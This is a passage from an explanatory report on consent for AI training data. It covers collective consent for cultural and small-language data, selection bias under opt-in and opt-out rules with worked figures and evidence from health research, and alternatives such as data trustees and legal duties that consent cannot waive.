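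Labels still have some value, because developers can't claim ignorance of them. Each has a permanent identifier that software can read, so a developer could exclude labelled material automatically, and a journalist or customer could ask why they hadn't. Contracts are stronger, because a user who breaks the terms of Mozilla Data Collective may face legal action, although someone who later finds a leaked copy hasn't agreed to those terms. Keeping the recordings on the community's own servers, as Craig's community is considering, gives the most control, but it costs money and does nothing about copies already in circulation.

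### Which cultural data suit collective consent?

Collective consent works best when an identifiable community shares the material and has a recognised way to make decisions, and when disclosure could harm people who never spoke to the developer.

| Data | Whose consent? |
|---|---|
| Restricted stories, songs and ceremonies | The community and the speaker |
| Archive recordings of an identifiable people | The community, and the speakers or their families where possible |
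| Speech in a small language | Each speaker, and a representative language body where one exists |
| Speech and writing in a language with millions of speakers | The individuals concerned |
| People's own values and their choices between AI answers | Each participant, with community advice on the questions |
| Averages from national surveys | No collective consent, but openness about their use and a way to challenge the result |
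| A user's chats and saved notes | The user |

Small languages are the hardest case for deciding who can consent. Everyday sentences reveal no secrets, and a speaker has a good claim to use her own language as she likes. But if a language has only 200 speakers, a few hours of recordings may be enough for a company to sell a synthetic version of it, and the other speakers would have to live with its errors. A language body should be able to set terms for a large public dataset of the language, but it shouldn't be able to stop a speaker from using an AI system in her own language or from letting its developer learn from her chats.

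## What do consent requirements cost, and are there better safeguards?

The main practical drawback of requiring consent is that a model learns only from people who agree to share cultural data, and those who refuse may want different things. The requirement can also make it harder to see which groups a model serves worst, and critics doubt that an "I agree" button gives people much protection.

### How refusals distort an average

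Selection bias is the error that arises when those who take part differ from those who do not. Let p be the share of people who agree, A the average answer among them and R the average among everyone else. The true average is pA + (1 − p)R, but the data show only A, so

error = A − [pA + (1 − p)R] = (1 − p) × (A − R)

In words, the error equals the share who refuse times the difference between those who agree and those who refuse.

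Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users opt in to data collection, and 70% of them favour a reply that tells a young woman to follow her parents' wishes, compared with 50% of the other users. The true figure for all users is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%, so the opt-in data overstate support by 16 percentage points. A million such volunteers would still give 70%, while a random sample of 1,000 users would usually come within about 3 points of the true figure.

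Training makes the error more serious. In the standard reward model, a reply with 70% support scores about 0.85 higher than its rival, while one with 54% support scores only 0.16 higher. The language model then trains on a gap about five times too wide and learns a clear preference where users are almost evenly split.

An opt-out rule usually loses far fewer people than an opt-in rule. If only 5% object, a percentage calculated from everyone else can't be off by more than 5 points, however unusual the objectors are. If 80% don't opt in, the error could in theory reach 80 points. This is a serious argument against opt-in for data meant to describe everybody.

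### When weighting can repair the error

Researchers often correct for selection bias by weighting, which means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose the chatbot has 900 users, and older users are more likely both to like the reply and to opt in.

| | Users | Opted in | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 360 | 120 | 90% |
| Under 50 | 540 | 60 | 30% |
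| Total | 900 | 180 | 54% of all users, 70% of those who opted in |

Older people make up 40% of users but two-thirds of volunteers. If the developer reduces their weight to 40%, the result is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%, which is exactly right. The correction works because volunteers in each age group think like other users their age.

Now suppose that people of all ages opt in at the same rate, but the volunteers trust technology companies more than other users do, and people who trust these companies tend to like the reply. The volunteers' ages already match the population's, so weighting by age changes nothing and the data still show 70%. The developer would have to weight by trust, which no census records.

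*Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in medical research. It examined the records of 2,202 patients at an American veterans' hospital who were due for a first prostate biopsy, which an ethics board had let the researchers use without written consent. Of these patients, 1,238 had given written consent to a second study, which required a blood sample. The biopsy found cancer in 58% of those who consented and 69% of those who didn't, so a study limited to the first group would have underestimated the overall rate of 63%. Weighting by race would have done little to correct this, because about 60% of both groups were Black.

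The gap remained after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, race and clinical measurements, but its size is uncertain. They estimate that the consenters' odds of cancer were 0.41 times those of the other patients overall, but 0.53 times among non-Black patients and 0.78 times among Black patients. An overall figure would normally lie between those two. Giving blood is also more demanding than sharing a record, so consent to data use alone might produce a smaller gap.

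Experts disagree about how often statistics can correct consent bias. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* cites Rothstein and Shoben, who claim that people overestimate the effect of this bias and that statistical techniques could correct it, but adds that others question this. Weighting, one such technique, is probably less reliable for values than for facts closely tied to age or region, because people of the same age and country disagree so much about values.

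Weighting also requires more personal data. To weight by religion, a developer has to ask every volunteer their religion, the kind of question that consent rules are meant to limit. If a community makes up 5% of the population but only 3 of 1,000 volunteers, each of those three has to count as nearly 17 people.

A better remedy is for the developer to randomly choose 100 of the 720 users who never responded and pay them well to answer one question, without asking for personal details. If 52 of them favour the reply, the new estimate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 52% = 55.6%, close to the truth. Some will ignore this request too, and the developer should not approach anyone who has clearly said no.

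### Who agrees to share data?

The best evidence on how asking for consent skews a sample comes from health research, because hospitals hold records on the patients who don't reply and can compare them with those who do. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked 161,604 eligible patients for permission to use their records, and 66.9% agreed. Those who agreed often differed from the rest in age, sex, race, income, education or health, but in no consistent direction. For example, of the six studies that looked at race, three found that white patients were more likely to take part and two found no difference. A developer therefore can't borrow a standard correction for this bias from earlier research.

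A later review found a clearer pattern, but from fewer studies. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) concludes that people who opt in tend to have more education and higher incomes. Both opt-in studies that compared education support this, but only one of the two that compared income does.

Consent rates also vary widely with how researchers ask. In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, 56.5% of people agreed when asked by post, 85.5% when asked in person or by phone, and 90.3% when the question was part of registration or intake. Postal studies that sent reminders averaged 75.5%, compared with 52.9% for those that didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so the method of asking may not explain the whole difference.

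The most relevant study for cultural data comes from Geneva, where the university hospitals wrote to 44,819 former patients asking to use their data in research. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) report in *REPRESENT* that only 23% signed. They compared those who signed with those who never replied, leaving out those who refused.

| Patients | Share who signed |
|---|---|
| Swiss | 32.3% |
| From other countries | 19.9% |
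| French speakers | 29.1% |
| Speakers of another language, form translated | 20.9% |
| Speakers of another language, form not translated | 15.4% |
| No religion | 29.7% |
| Any religion | 26.8% |

Training data from the people who signed would underrepresent foreigners, speakers of minority languages and, to a lesser extent, religious people, who are the same groups cultural alignment is supposed to help. Part of this bias arose because the hospitals first sent the letter in French, even though the form existed in other languages. They could have improved the invitation and still required consent.

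A developer could reduce selection bias while keeping opt-in by putting more effort into recruiting, which means inviting a random sample, writing in each person's language, paying for their time and following up. If this raised participation in the chatbot example from 20% to 60% and the difference between the groups stayed at 20 points, the error would fall from 16 points to 8. But the difference might grow, because the people still missing would be the most reluctant. Good recruitment is also expensive. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a Canadian disease register that spent a quarter of its budget on seeking consent and enrolled only 50.6% of patients.

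### How much the default decides

The default can strongly affect how many people participate. *Parent perspectives on consent for the linkage of data* (Berry, Ryan and colleagues, 2013) reports an Australian trial that asked parents to let researchers link their children's vaccination and hospital records to check that vaccines were safe. Participation was 21% among the 564 parents randomly assigned to opt-in and 96% among the 565 assigned to opt-out.

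Since the assignment was random, the two groups of parents should have had similar preferences. About 21% actively agreed in one group and 4% actively refused in the other, so roughly 75% would have accepted either default, and neither result shows what those parents wanted.

Defaults have less effect when taking part requires effort. *Ethical issues in implementation research* also describes a trial in which patients with angina had to attend a clinic. *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients* tested two ways of inviting people to monitor their blood pressure remotely.

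| What people had to do under opt-out | Took part under opt-in | Took part under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (vaccine records) | 21% | 96% |
| Attend a clinic (angina) | 38% | 50% |
| Agree to remote monitoring (blood pressure) | 33.9% | 37.5% |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. In another trial, *Effect of opt-in versus opt-out framing on trial recruitment*, an opt-out invitation more than tripled enrolment, with the largest gains among Black patients. But the researchers also phoned the people in the opt-out group, so they can't separate the effect of the calls from the effect of the default.

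Training on chats resembles the vaccine study, because users contribute without doing anything extra. Evidence from websites also suggests that few people change such settings. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined the signals that websites use to refuse AI training. The refusal was on for 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the platform switched it on by default, but for at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. Platform defaults accounted for 78% of all refusals on the study's lists of Czech sites. A website's refusal may therefore reflect its platform's choice more than its owner's.

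Users who leave training switched on may not know about it, in which case their silence can't count as agreement. DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, run in June 2026, found that 58% of American adults were uncomfortable with how companies use their chats to train AI. According to PPC Land's *duckduckgo survey finds 56 of ai enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*, 53% of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that companies do this. DuckDuckGo is a search company that markets itself on privacy, so it benefits from such findings.

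Some users who know they can opt out still struggle to do so. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), one user complained that ChatGPT's setting had been renamed "improve the model for everyone", which doesn't mention training, and that the guides still used the old name.

Chat data cover only people who use the product, whether collection is opt-in or opt-out. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults who never use chatbots why they don't, and common reasons were lack of interest and concerns about privacy and accuracy. Chat data therefore leave out many of the people most worried about privacy, and a developer can learn what they value only by recruiting them separately.

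### Groups that nobody counts

A developer without data on a group can't show that its model serves that group badly, and the group can't easily prove it either. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people whose work involved checking algorithms for unfairness, at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all described limited access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Their companies usually had data on age and gender, but seldom on race outside employment, healthcare and some financial services. Many therefore tested for the kinds of bias they could measure. One interviewee said that gender took priority "because we can do something about that".

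Another interviewee gave an example of how such data can help. A hospital model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff looked for the cause and found no materials about the infection in Spanish. Without records of patients' languages, the hospital would probably have missed this problem, which a leaflet could help to solve.

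However, privacy rules are only one reason companies lack this data. Some interviewees said their employers feared lawsuits if they found discrimination without a plan to correct it, so not looking was safer. Relaxing consent requirements would not remove that fear. Andrus and colleagues reject the idea that the next step should be simply to lower the barriers to collection.

Users may also have good reason to refuse. A social media team that wanted to make its search results more diverse asked users whether they would share more demographic information. The users said no, and wondered what the platform would stop showing them if they shared it. Some of the interviewees weren't confident that their companies would use data collected for fairness tests only for those tests.

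The best reply is to collect sensitive details only for audits, from a few hundred paid participants in each group who agree to that one use. But selection bias affects audits too. If 30% of the people invited from a minority group agree, and they are 10 points more satisfied with the model than those who decline, the audit will overstate the group's satisfaction by 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. That is more than the 5-point margin of error for a random sample of 380. Auditors should therefore publish the share who agreed in each group, as well as the number who took part.

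### Does consent shift the blame?

The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that most consent to data use is a fiction. He criticises the American practice of treating people who don't opt out as having agreed, because it counts inaction as a choice. He considers the European practice of asking for express consent better but still flawed, because it floods people with requests from thousands of organisations, and even experts can't fully predict what algorithms will do with personal data.

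Reading every privacy policy would take too long. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (Susser, 2019) cites a 2008 estimate that the average person would need 244 hours a year to read the policies of the websites she visited. Even a careful reader can't know what a company will later combine her data with. A user might agree to share her recipe requests in March and her questions about a wedding in June without realising that together they suggest her religion. Privacy also has value for society as a whole, and critics doubt that people should be able to give it up individually.

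If people can't understand what they agree to, asking them may mainly protect the company. Susser suggests that "notice-and-waiver" would be a more accurate name for the system, because a person who consents takes on responsibility for the outcome. For example, if users' religions leaked, the developer could point out that every user had ticked the box. Corren calls the work that falls on individuals the "consent burden". It includes understanding the terms, deciding, and going to court if something goes wrong. Corren sees a heavy burden as a sign that companies probably have too much power.

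Designers have tried to make consent more meaningful by layering it, putting the most important facts first and leaving the details for people who want them. Solove doubts that this works, because short notices leave out too much. But a notice for a preference dataset has less to explain than one for a whole company. It could state in four sentences who gets the answers, whether they will train a model, who else may use them and when withdrawal stops being possible.

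In the vaccine trial, parents who opted in remembered and understood the study's purpose better than those who didn't opt out. The trial doesn't show that opting in caused this, since parents who understood the letter may have been more likely to answer it. Most parents in the trial understood data linkage poorly.

With renewed consent, researchers handle unforeseen uses of data by asking participants again when the purpose changes. This respects participants' choices better than one broad permission, but some drop out each time. If 80% agree at each request, about 33% (0.8^5) remain after five. Only 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants returned for PRISM-X. Renewed consent therefore suits rare, major changes, such as the sale of a research dataset to a company, better than it suits the release of each new model.

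Susser argues for keeping notices even where consent fails. A person may understand too little to sign away her rights but enough to spot something odd, such as a recipe app that sends data about her religion to another firm. Notices also help people who advocate for users. These benefits are a good reason to require transparency even when developers don't need permission.

### Four alternatives compared

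Other safeguards can take over some of the work that consent is supposed to do. The table includes opt-in for comparison.

| Safeguard | Who decides how the data are used? | What it protects best | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in consent | The person | Her freedom to refuse | People who don't respond |
| Opt-out with legitimate interest | The developer, unless she objects | Representation of ordinary users | Objectors and non-users, while users who don't know have no real say |
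| Synthetic data | The developer | The privacy of people who would otherwise supply data | Communities the generating model knows little about |
| Independent data trustee | A body outside the company | Sensitive details used in audits | Groups too small to report on safely |
| Duties that consent can't waive | Lawmakers and regulators | People who never read notices | People whose harm no regulator notices |

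Opt-out has considerable public support in medicine. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes a citizens' jury on the use of patients' anonymised data. By the end, 79% of jurors considered opt-out appropriate, while support for fully informed opt-in had fallen from 67% to 46%. Participants in *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* accepted opt-out for training AI on health records if the research was transparent, brought clear health benefits and gave people enough opportunity to refuse. Most of these participants had some personal connection with stroke. People may be less willing to accept opt-out when a company is training a chatbot for profit.

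A low refusal rate also makes opt-out data representative, so organisations have a reason not to advertise the option to refuse. A participant in *The European Health Data Space*, a study of the EU's planned system for sharing health data, said, "You want people not even to think about opting out".

Even if few users opt out overall, the data can be badly wrong about a minority. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of users and half of its members opt out, while nobody else does. Only 5% of users are missing. But if 60% of the members who stay favour a reply and only 20% of those who leave do, measured support in the minority will be 60% when the true figure is 40%. A developer that relies on opt-out should therefore use paid samples to check the groups most likely to object. In the EU, it also can't rely on legitimate interest alone to use data about religion or ethnicity.

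Researchers can generate synthetic data without asking anyone for consent, but these data can't correct a bias in the data they're based on. If a model is trained on the volunteers in the first example, about 70% of the simulated users it generates will favour the reply, and generating a million of them won't bring that figure closer to 54%. Synthetic data are more useful for audits that use invented names and dialects, because these don't depend on what real people prefer.

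An independent data trustee holds people's sensitive details so that the developer doesn't have to. In an audit, participants would tell the trustee their religion or ethnicity and rate the model's answers under a code instead of their names. The trustee would match the two and send the developer only the results for each group. Andrus and colleagues describe a similar arrangement inside American banks, where compliance teams with special access test models for racial bias, while the engineers who build the models never see anyone's race.

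That separation protects the data, but it can leave engineers unsure what went wrong. The trustee also has to decide which groups to compare, and a company may ignore its findings. Its reports can expose people in small groups, since reporting that nobody in a group of four was satisfied reveals all four people's answers. The trustee also depends on volunteers, so it reduces selection bias only if people trust it more than they trust the developer.

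Solove proposes keeping consent but giving it much less power. Consent would allow only limited uses, and companies would have four duties regardless of what a user had agreed to: to obtain consent appropriately, respect reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risk. An assistant that remembers a user's religion to help plan her dinners could presumably not pass it to a political campaign, even if the terms allowed this. Susser compares such limits to food safety rules, which protect diners who never inspect the kitchen.

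Of the four alternatives, these duties best answer the complaint that people don't read notices, and they don't shrink the dataset by requiring everyone to respond. They would also suit people who care more about a developer's loyalty than about settings. But they are hard to enforce, because words like "reasonable" and "loyal" leave much to the judgment of regulators, who may not notice harm to a small community, especially if nobody has collected data about it. Strict rules can also override people's wishes, and Solove accepts that some people gladly trade their data for a discount or a free service.

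The duties also do little to make the data representative. A developer could treat every user's data loyally and still train its model on the values of the few people who volunteered.
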